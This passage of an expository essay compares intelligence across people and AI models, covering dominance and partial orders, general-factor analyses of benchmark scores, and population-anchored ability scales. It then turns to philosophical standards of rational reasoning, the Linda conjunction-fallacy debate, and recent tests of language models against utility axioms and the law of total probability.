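| | Contracts | Accounts | Total with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
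| R | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

If contracts have a weight of 0.9, P's total is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and P is far ahead of Q. Reversing the weights puts Q far ahead of P. They tie when the weights are equal, so which is better depends entirely on which task matters more.

R beats P and Q on both tasks, so it ranks above them however the tasks are weighted. R therefore dominates P and Q, meaning that it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs can be ordered and others can't. R is above P and Q, but neither P nor Q is above the other.

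Dominance also avoids a problem with units. A weighted total treats a tenth of a point in contracts as equivalent to some number of points in accounts, which is dubious if one examiner marks much more harshly than the other. To show that R dominates P, the firm only needs to know who did better on each task.

The drawback is that dominance becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If two candidates were evenly matched and their results on ten tasks were independent, the chance that one of them would win all ten is 1 in 512. If the tasks include all computable environments, no policy dominates any other. Legg and Hutter give an example in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. An intelligent player soon learns to say yes every time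 and is shot, while a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival from the moment they first act differently.

That matters less to the firm, because the job doesn't involve tasks like those. The job limits which tasks count, and usually how much weight each can have. If the partners agree that contracts should count for at least 60 per cent, P beats Q by at least 0.12, so they don't need to settle on an exact weight.

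### Realism and pluralism about intelligence

One might still ask whether such scores reflect a single thing, intelligence, that people and machines have more or less of. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that AI researchers are spread out between two answers, often without realising it. Realists hold that

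- a single computational process makes up intelligence in every system that has it;
- scientists can discover what this process is; and
- we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it.

Pluralists deny all three. They think intelligence consists of many processes that have no common measure, that we can understand each process only in the surroundings where it developed, and that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is either impossible or meaningless.

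Desert ants are one of the pluralists' examples. An ant keeps track of how far it has walked and in which directions, and uses this to work out a straight line home. The method suits a featureless desert but would do badly in a forest, where obstacles block straight lines and landmarks are more useful. Realists reply that ants and people use different means to solve the same problem, which is finding their way with uncertain information. Pluralists answer that only an outside observer sees one problem, and that the ant and the person face different problems because they are different creatures in different places.

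Oldenburg and colleagues note that people can mix the two views. Someone might believe that a universal process exists but still test AI systems one subject at a time because nobody has a good universal test.

The realist claims are also more independent of each other than the label suggests. Ranking systems by their results doesn't require a shared process. Legg and Hutter count only rewards, and say they would give full credit to an agent that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table. R would beat P in the firm's tests even if one were a machine and the other a person who worked in a completely different way. Discovering a shared process also wouldn't settle how the firm should weigh contracts against accounts.

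Oldenburg and colleagues describe a serious problem with strict pluralism. If we judge each creature only by how well it copes with its own surroundings, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes between them. They suggest that a pluralist might instead talk about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others, how efficient it is given its circumstances, or how innovative it is compared with other agents. They regard these properties as relative to a particular set of species. But calling one system more dangerous or more innovative than another still compares the two, and it is hard to see why "better at solving problems" would be less meaningful, provided the speaker says which problems.

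### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a more moderate view. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do and accept that it comes in degrees, but they deny that the many goals and environments can be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices. If one person listed all the types of task, weighted them, and calculated that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, another could use an equally plausible list and get a very different figure.

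Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think we can rank people and AI systems on one scale by counting only the tasks that people care about, because those tasks are a tiny and self-serving selection. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they achieve very few of their goals in the deep sea. They would seem slow if they were judged by the tasks that dolphins favour.

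Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and the intelligence of AI "strange". These labels describe how closely an intelligence resembles ours, without ranking one above the other. A strange intelligence can combine abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that hardly any person would make. For example, an image-recognition program can mislabel a photograph after engineers make changes too slight for people to see. Some critics have concluded that these programs never understood the pictures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and no one concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

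They argue that one ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that an AI system is unintelligent overall, and that a high IQ test score doesn't prove that it is intelligent overall. Skill at IQ-test puzzles may go along with many other skills in people, but we shouldn't assume that it does in a machine.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that people and AI models can struggle with the same test for different reasons. They gave adapted psychological tests to ten models and small groups of people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for opening a box that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so most of their difficulty had been remembering the moves. The models always had the record, but they had trouble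 using the information in front of them. Several scored close to zero on the harder version when they saw the boxes only as a picture, and GPT-5 went from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with text.

Eleven people is a very small sample, and GPT-5 and the other models in the study are no longer the strongest. Newer models may not have these weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as their architectures differ, but this doesn't follow from their argument. Different architectures explain why an AI system's strengths and weaknesses come in unfamiliar combinations, but don't guarantee that the weaknesses will last. A very strange intelligence could in time be better than us at everything we care about, as R is better than P.

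Their argument also allows more ranking than they suggest. They discourage asking which type of entity is smarter, and by how much. Yet they grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", a comparison that holds under nearly any choice of weights. They have a good case against giving everyone a precise score, but we don't need precise scores for a partial order, which can rank some pairs and leave others unranked.

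### Do the abilities of AI models go together?

How much the choice of weights matters depends partly on whether those who are better at one task are usually better at the others too. If they are, dominance will be common, and changing the weights will alter few rankings. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. He proposed that a general factor, which he called g, contributes to performance on all the tests.

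Researchers measure the strength of such a factor by finding the weighted total of the test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. With five unrelated tests, the best total would capture 20 per cent of the variation. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, it would capture 60 per cent, and if all the correlations were perfect, 100 per cent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60 per cent as the typical figure for people.

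Krakauer applied the method to AI, using the scores of 39 language models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI). Only 42 per cent of the possible scores were present. Eight of the benchmarks had enough scores to compare with one another, and all 28 correlations among them were positive, with an average of 0.82. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and advanced science. For these models, a single factor captured 90 per cent of the variation, much more than a single factor does in people.

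One reason is that later models are better than early ones at everything, so the scores would rise together even if the abilities had little else in common. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77 per cent, which is still high.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is much less certain than the rise. He divided the models into periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks. The main factor's share was 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent for the next six months, and 64 per cent after that, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. But these figures come from eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't establish a trend. When he instead added the models one at a time and kept the earlier ones in, the share stayed above 90 per cent and ended at 93.

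He also reports that once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Much of this negative correlation results from the calculation itself. The factor in his data is close to a plain average of the five scores, so what remains for each model after removing it sums to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, pure noise would give an average correlation of about −0.25. Even with the factor removed, though, hard mathematics correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming. This hints at two separate groups of skills, but the data cover only nineteen models.

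Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, had more data and fixed his hypotheses in advance. On 6 July 2026, he collected scores from a public leaderboard for the 421 configurations that had results on enough of the benchmarks to qualify. (A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so one model can appear several times.) His main tests use the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve imitate paid work or tasks that require an AI to use tools, and Zhu wanted to know whether these economic benchmarks measure anything that the more academic ones miss.

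By the standard statistical rule, the benchmark scores contain only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks have in common. Release dates accounted for about half of the differences between models on this first factor. Adjusting for dates reduced this share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but with so few configurations the true change could be anything from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5.

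Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77.1 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors accounted for 80.8 per cent. The improvement is small but larger than chance would explain, and it held up when he kept only one configuration for each of 89 distinct models. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average, so the extra information isn't limited to economic tasks. The advantage appeared with the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

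One number captures most of the differences among AI models, but a buyer who looks only at that number loses a little useful information. The loss could be greater for someone choosing among models released in the same month, because the number largely reflects how recent a model is, which doesn't help to separate models of the same age.

### Why a factor among AI models isn't a scale for people

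People and AI models can each have a general factor without lying on the same scale. A made-up example shows why. Three AI models and three people take a mathematics test and a test of picture puzzles, each marked out of 100.

| | Mathematics | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 30 |
| Model C | 80 | 50 |
| Ana | 10 | 60 |
| Ben | 20 | 70 |
| Cara | 30 | 80 |

Among the models, scores in mathematics and on the puzzles are perfectly correlated, and the same is true among the people. Each group therefore has a general factor that accounts for all the differences in its members' scores, and its members rank in the same order however the tests are weighted. But every model beats every person at mathematics and loses to every person at the puzzles, so no model can be ranked against any person without choosing weights. Across all six, the correlation between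 the tests is negative, at about −0.41. The two factors describe differences within each group, so they can't be used to compare Cara with Model C.

The factors may also have different causes. Researchers disagree about why people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Some think one underlying capacity is responsible, and others think that different tests draw on overlapping skills, or that skills strengthen each other as a child grows up. Krakauer points out that AI models differ from an ordinary sample of people in ways that could produce a common factor. Companies design each model to improve on the last, train their models on much the same internet text, and work to raise their scores on known benchmarks. A general factor with these causes might reflect how the AI industry builds models more than a capacity that models share with people.

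Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but they also found that models and people fail at different parts of the same tests. On Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test, people got about 81 per cent right with pictures and about 44 per cent with patterns made of letters and symbols. The models tended to do better with text than with pictures. This contrast is rough, because the figure for people with pictures comes from an earlier study and the two formats used different questions. The same score on such a test may therefore mean something different for a model than for a person.

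### Scales anchored to the world's population

A better way to compare people with AI is to test both on the same questions and specify which people are meant. Claims about "human level" are often vague on this point. On one set of very hard science questions, specialists average about 70 per cent. A model that scored 60 per cent would be below human level if "human" meant a specialist, but well above it if it meant someone picked at random from the world's population.

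Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using everyone in the world as the reference group. They work with 18 separate scales for such things as reasoning, comprehension, attention and various kinds of knowledge. The level of a question depends on how rare it is to answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the proportion of the world's people who would succeed and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, one person in ten would succeed at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a hundred thousand at level 5.

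An earlier version of the scales assumed a base of 10 for all of them. AI models had rated each question from 0 to 5 using written descriptions of the levels, and Romero and colleagues checked these ratings against estimates of how many people would succeed. The fitted base was about 32 for questions where the main difficulty is the volume of material, and about 5 for knowledge. Only about one person in 1,000 would therefore succeed on a question two levels up on the volume scale, compared with about one in 26 on the knowledge scale. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so the questions rated as harder were hardly any harder for people. Comparing an AI's level 2 on one scale with its level 2 on another would therefore have been badly misleading.

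The estimate of how many people would succeed is the weak point, because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues took results from existing tests, such as international assessments of schoolchildren. They gave a language model each question, a description of the people who had answered it and the proportion who got it right, then asked the model to estimate what proportion of all people would answer correctly.

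Romero and colleagues could check part of this method by asking language models to predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 when everyone was assumed to do as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, a set of school tests in mathematics and science from many countries, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was between about 0.5 and 0.7, while the subgroup's unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83. By that measure, the language models made the estimates worse on TIMSS, which is the more international test and so closer to the method's intended use. The researchers acknowledge that language models have Western biases, which could affect a scale meant for everyone.

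Even with perfectly calibrated scales, an AI system would have 18 levels instead of one. Romero and colleagues report that, relative to people, current systems score higher on knowledge than on other dimensions. Combining the levels into a single rank would again raise the problem of how to weight them. The separate levels are often more useful than a single rank because a hospital and a law firm can each look at the ones that matter for their work.

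Scales of this kind also have an upper limit. With a base of 10, something that only one person in the world could do would be at about level 9.9. AI systems have now proved conjectures that no one had managed to prove, and all such achievements lie beyond the end of the scale, because its levels depend on how many people can do something. A researcher could use the scale to show that two systems had both passed every living person at mathematics, but not which was further ahead.

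## Are some ways of reasoning better than others?

An examiner who accepts only 10 as the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 assumes that good reasoners prefer simple patterns. People usually accept this assumption, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes one way of forming beliefs or making choices better than another. The main standards they have proposed are agreement with our considered judgments, coherence, truth, and success in getting what we value.

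### Reflective equilibrium

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference by adjusting them and our particular inferences until they agree. We change a rule if it leads to a conclusion we refuse to accept, and we give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Suppose a man starts with the rule that whatever has always happened will go on happening. He has woken up every morning of his life, so by this rule he will never die. He can't accept that, so he changes the rule. John Rawls, who used a similar method for moral principles, called the end point "reflective equilibrium". Goodman admitted that the process was circular, but he thought that rules of inference need no other justification.

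The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen built on this in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), where he argued that it cannot. He compared reasoning to grammar. Linguists work out the grammar of English from what native speakers find acceptable, so they can't sensibly conclude that native speakers in general have it wrong, although speakers do slip when they are tired or distracted. Cohen thought that the standards of good reasoning also come from ordinary people's considered judgments. A psychologist who describes people's underlying ability to reason has to start from the same judgments, so the ability and the standard must match. He concluded that if people look irrational in an experiment, they have slipped, they lack some schooling, or the experimenter has applied the wrong standard.

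In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, the philosopher Stich (1988) objects that bad rules can survive reflection too. Many people believe that a seven becomes more likely each time the dice fail to produce one. This is the gambler's fallacy, and it is a mistake because earlier throws don't affect later ones. Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued that many of these people would endorse the rule if someone spelled it out for them. The logician Henry Coppée did endorse it, in an 1874 textbook which taught that the longer a face fails to appear, the closer it comes to being certain. Few of us would say that Coppée's bets were justified because he had thought about the rule.

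A defender of reflective equilibrium can make the test harder to pass. One proposal requires people's rules to fit their views about language, knowledge and the mind as well. Another, which Stich and Nisbett once made, counts only the considered judgments of experts. Stich replies that a person with outlandish philosophical views could reach an equilibrium that includes outlandish rules, and that a whole community of experts could go wrong together. We could define the experts as the people who reason well, but then we would already need to know what good reasoning is, and this problem seems hard to avoid. Reflection is still a good way to find mistakes, since people often drop a rule when they see what it implies, but a bad rule can pass the test.

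### Coherence

Coherence is a more exact standard. Under logic, a person shouldn't hold beliefs that contradict each other. Under probability theory, the chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Utility theory, which deals with choices, has similar rules for preferences.

Breaking these rules can cost money. A woman who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of no rain should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and another 60 pence for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. She spends £1.20 and gets £1 back whatever the weather. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea can lose money too. If he has tea, he will pay a penny to swap it for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to get his tea back.

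Coherence doesn't guarantee truth, because it concerns only how a person's beliefs fit together. For example, a gambler who wrongly thinks that coins have a memory could coherently give the first toss an even chance of heads and the second a 70 per cent chance of coming out different from the first.

| Two tosses | The gambler's probability | True probability for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| head, head | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.25 |
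| head, tail | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.25 |
| tail, head | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.25 |
| tail, tail | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.25 |

His probabilities add up to 1, and no set of bets at his odds is certain to lose him money, but they are still wrong. After a head, he will pay up to 70 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the next toss is a tail, though the ticket is worth only 50 pence on average. His sister puts the chance of heads at 0.5 and the chance of tails at 0.49, so she is slightly incoherent but much closer to the truth.

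Some theorists accept that we can ask only for coherence. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that no experience could prove a person's probability for a single event right or wrong, as the psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) recounts in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*. By that standard, the gambler's figures are as rational as anyone's.

### Truth

Most people would say more against the gambler than that. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), the philosopher Alvin Goldman judged ways of thinking by whether they lead to true beliefs. On his account, a belief is justified if it comes from a psychological process that produces a high enough proportion of true beliefs. For example, checking a timetable, unlike guessing, usually gives people true beliefs about train times.

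How well a way of reasoning works depends on where people use it. In *Epistemic relativism*, Stich imagines two people whom a demon starts feeding systematically misleading evidence. One reasons as we do and acquires more and more false beliefs. The other has always drawn mad conclusions from what she sees, and she may now do rather well, because only a mad reasoner would take the demon's evidence to point to the truth. Even without a demon, believing what people tell you works well in an honest village but badly in an inbox full of scams. Stich suspects that the best way of reasoning also depends on such things as whether a society has writing and how much science and mathematics it has developed.

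Goldman dealt with demon cases by asking how a process would perform in "normal worlds", where our general beliefs about the world are true. He chose these worlds because judging processes by them best fits our intuitions about which beliefs are justified. In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich (1991) asks why we should care about fitting those intuitions. Judging processes in other sets of worlds would give us slightly different notions of justification, and he thinks we use ours only because we happened to inherit it.

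### Getting what one values

Stich has the same complaint about any theory that settles how to reason by analysing what words such as "justified" and "rational" mean. Other cultures may judge beliefs in other terms. He cites a 1986 study of the Yoruba, a West African people, by Barry Hallen and J. Olubi Sodipo. Hallen and Sodipo reported that the Yoruba word *mo*, which dictionaries translate as "knowledge", covers only what a person has witnessed directly. Most of science would therefore not count as *mo*, because people learn it by inference or from others. If we and the Yoruba each reason in ways that count as good in our own language, that does not help anyone choose between the two ways of reasoning.

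Stich would instead judge a way of reasoning by how well it helps people get what they value, such as happiness, power over nature or having children. He imagines a genie who offers to change how our minds work, either to give us more justified beliefs or to give us more true ones. Stich thinks that once we see the matter clearly, most of us won't find either offer especially tempting.

Stich argues that truth is as arbitrary a notion as justification. The belief that the ancient philosopher Thales drank water is true if he drank H₂O. But we could define "truth*" so that the belief is true* if he drank either H₂O or some other liquid, XYZ. Stich sees nothing special about ordinary truth among the many notions like this, and he thinks some of the others would serve our purposes better.

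This part of Stich's case is weak. A false belief can be lucky, as when someone gets the time wrong and misses a ferry that sinks, but nobody can tell in advance which false beliefs will be lucky. A traveller who wants to catch a train is better off believing the truth about when it leaves. Stich's own standard also depends on truth, because to choose the way of reasoning that makes people happiest, we need a true answer about which one does. His argument works better as a warning that people want things besides truth, and that a way of reasoning can be good for one purpose and poor for another.

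### Does pluralism make all reasoning equally good?

Stich defends normative cognitive pluralism, the view that several very different ways of reasoning may be equally good. He argues that the best way to reason can differ from person to person because people have different values and surroundings. In *Cognitive pluralism*, he distinguishes this view from the claim that people in different cultures do reason differently. Many social scientists who accepted that claim concluded that other peoples reasoned worse.

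Pluralism doesn't imply that all ways of reasoning are equally good. Several can reach the same goal while others fail. Stich rejects the slogan "anything goes" and points out that if we judge ways of reasoning by truth, they will rarely be equally good for a given person in a given setting.

Some reasoning also fails by all of these standards. Suppose the gambler has a cousin who agrees that coins have no memory but still pays 70 pence for the ticket on tails, because tails feels due. His probabilities are incoherent, his expectations are false, he loses money, and when a friend points out the conflict, he admits that the bet made no sense. Someone who treats every toss as even does better on coherence, truth, money and reflection, so her reasoning ranks above the cousin's however we weigh the standards. The gambler ranks below her but above his cousin, since he is at least coherent.

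Other ways of reasoning have no fixed order. A patient who overestimates her chances of recovery may be happier than one who judges them correctly, but less prepared if things go badly. Which of them reasons better depends on how much happiness matters compared with truth. Ways of reasoning therefore form a partial order, as do people and AI systems when one is better at mathematics and the other at picture puzzles.

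### Linda the bank teller

The best-known dispute about whether people reason badly concerns a fictional woman named Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second option.

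This breaks the conjunction rule,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

which means that two things can't both be true more often than one of them is. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 women in 100 who resemble Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by representativeness, meaning that people judge probability by how much Linda resembles a typical member of each group. She resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. When students ranked eight descriptions of Linda by probability, their average ranking was almost identical to other students' ranking by resemblance, with a correlation of .98.

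Misunderstanding may explain some of the students' answers, but not all of them. If a list contains both "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist", a reader may take the shorter option to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling this out. When students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82 per cent still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When the shorter option was reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent still judged the feminist bank teller more likely. When students were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent picked the feminist bank teller. Education helped more. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent broke the rule on the nine-point scale.

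Doctors made the same error with symptoms. Tversky and Kahneman gave internists problems about patients' symptoms. In one, a woman had a blood clot in her lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely causes partial paralysis. On average, 91 per cent of the doctors ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a common one as more probable than the rare symptom. Sixty of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too.

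When twenty-four other doctors discussed their errors as a group, none defended them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. That fits Cohen's argument, since he would call the errors slips. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students an argument for each answer, 65 per cent preferred the argument from resemblance to the argument from the conjunction rule. One student accepted the rule and explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Cohen also couldn't defend the answer by using his alternative theory of probability, in which probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Tversky and Kahneman note that the conjunction rule holds there too.

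### Gigerenzer's objection

Gigerenzer argues that the people who chose the feminist bank teller didn't violate the laws of probability. Many statisticians are frequentists, who hold that probabilities are long-run frequencies, such as the share of women over 60 who have breast cancer. For a strict frequentist, a single event has no probability, so probability theory doesn't apply to the question of how likely Linda is to be a bank teller. Gigerenzer accuses Tversky and Kahneman of treating one disputed school of statistics as the only standard of good reasoning.

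He also argues that people do much better when the question is about frequencies. In 1988 Klaus Fiedler asked people how many of 100 women who fit Linda's description were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Only 22 per cent broke the rule, compared with 91 per cent when people ranked the statements by probability. In a second experiment, which varied the number of women, the figures were 17 and 83 per cent.

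Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found a similar effect with a version of the virus problem, in which only about 2 per cent of people with a positive test result are infected. When they asked for the chance that someone with a positive result was ill, 12 per cent of students answered correctly, compared with 76 per cent when they described 1,000 people and asked how many of those who tested positive would be ill. Another 25 students first marked the sick people and the positive results on a grid of squares, and 23 of them answered correctly.

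Gigerenzer's objection to the standard is less convincing than his evidence about wording. The students who bet on Linda didn't need a theory of probability to see their mistake, since a bet on "bank teller" pays out whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does. Tversky and Kahneman also ran an experiment that frequentists have no reason to reject. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence of colours turned up. Two of the choices were

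- red, green, red, red, red; and
- green, red, green, red, red, red.

The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't win unless the shorter one wins too. But it has a higher proportion of green, so it looks more like what this die would produce, and 65 per cent of the students who played for real money chose it. These students were incoherent, misjudged the odds, and reduced their chance of winning $25, so they failed by most of the standards philosophers have proposed.

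Asking about frequencies doesn't always prevent mistakes, either. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in *-ing* they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was about 13. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with *n* as the sixth letter. Their median was about 5, even though every seven-letter word ending in *-ing* has *n* in that place. In *On the reality of cognitive illusions*, their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky argued that judgments of frequency are also open to large and systematic biases. Gigerenzer answered the same year, in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, that he had never simply claimed that frequencies make all illusions disappear, and that his models predict when judgments of frequency will be accurate. He also complained that terms such as "representativeness" are too vague to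 predict anything. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dale Griffin take Kahneman and Tversky's side in a passage that appears in the forum post *So you think you're a Bayesian?*. They report that frequencies sometimes improve judgment, sometimes make it worse and quite often change little.

Gigerenzer later developed a standard he calls ecological rationality, by which a method is rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. In one of his earlier examples, a television quiz panel guesses a guest's profession by asking yes-or-no questions. The producers didn't pick the guest at random, so the panel would do badly if it followed the textbook method and started from how common each profession is. Patients aren't a random sample of the population either. They usually see a doctor because they have symptoms, so a doctor may have a good reason to ignore how rare a disease is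 in the whole population.

This standard resembles Goldman's, since both depend on results in a particular setting. It can justify judging by resemblance as a habit because, as Tversky and Kahneman themselves say, common things are usually more typical than rare ones. It can't justify the answer about Linda, because feminist bank tellers don't outnumber bank tellers in any environment. The two sides partly answer different questions. Kahneman and Tversky show that people make real errors, and Gigerenzer shows that many similar people can reason correctly when the question is put in a better form. Anyone who reports how irrational people are should therefore say how the researchers worded the questions.

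### AI models and the rules of choice

The Linda problem was published more than forty years ago, so the right answer may have been in an AI system's training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test of a decision model called Jev on a problem of this type. Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times but got an edited version with the same logical structure wrong all 500 times, giving the correct answer an average probability of less than 3 per cent. Reversing the order of the options never changed its choice. A model that followed the conjunction rule would have answered both versions correctly.

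A general score for rationality also depends on which standards go into it. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined questionnaires, reasoning problems and games. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Zhou and colleagues counted betrayal as rational when the game had a fixed number of rounds, and good joint results as rational when it had no end. Game theorists can justify this difference, because the threat of future punishment can make cooperation the better choice in an endless game. Still, a model that always cooperates will look irrational in one part of the benchmark and highly rational in another.

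Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used a narrower standard. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices obey four axioms, the person chooses as if maximising the average of some measure of value, which economists call utility. Tak and colleagues turned each axiom into questions for language models:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the reasoner prefers one or is indifferent. A model chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and then chose again with the options in reverse order. It failed if its choice changed or if it said that it couldn't compare them.
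- **Transitivity.** Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Some of these questions were moral ones, such as whether it is better to tell a lie that saves a life or to stay silent and let someone die.
- **Continuity.** If $30 is better than $20 and $20 is better than $10, then some gamble between $30 and $10 is exactly as good as a certain $20. The researchers raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5, and checked that the model switched to the gamble only once.
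- **Independence.** Mixing the same third outcome into both options doesn't reverse a preference. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67 per cent chance of $30 to a 67 per cent chance of $20, if both gambles otherwise pay $10.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that answered at once. Telling a model to act as if it were afraid or angry made it slightly less consistent. The experiments used small open models such as Qwen3-4B, which are far weaker than the leading systems.

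Completeness is the most doubtful of the four as a test of rationality. A person who can't say whether a career in music would be better than one in medicine isn't obviously reasoning badly, but Tak and colleagues would mark the same reply from a model as a failure.

They also found a clearer case of incoherence. They asked Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning switched on, to price everyday objects such as a mug and an umbrella. On average, it would sell an object for as little as $5.17 but pay as much as $7.89 to buy one. (People tend to do the opposite, asking more for something they own than they would pay for it.) A trader who could hold the model to these averages would make $2.72 on each object by selling it to the model and buying it back.

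### AI models and total probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven much stronger models on a rule of probability theory. The law of total probability is

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z),

where X is the event in question, z runs over the possible explanations or circumstances, and P(X | z) is the probability of X if z is the case.

In one of Potash's problems, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model sees how often each source's past reports were right. The correct probability that one newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation so that the model couldn't adjust a new answer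 to fit its earlier ones. He then compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the figure its other answers implied.

He measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which going from 1 to 2 per cent is about as large a change as going from 33 to 50. Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three different wordings. If a gap changes direction from one wording to the next, the model's answers are merely unsteady and averaging several will help, but if the gap stays, its judgments conflict.

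| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

(The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap because Potash calculated it on fewer questions and in a way that gives large gaps more weight.)

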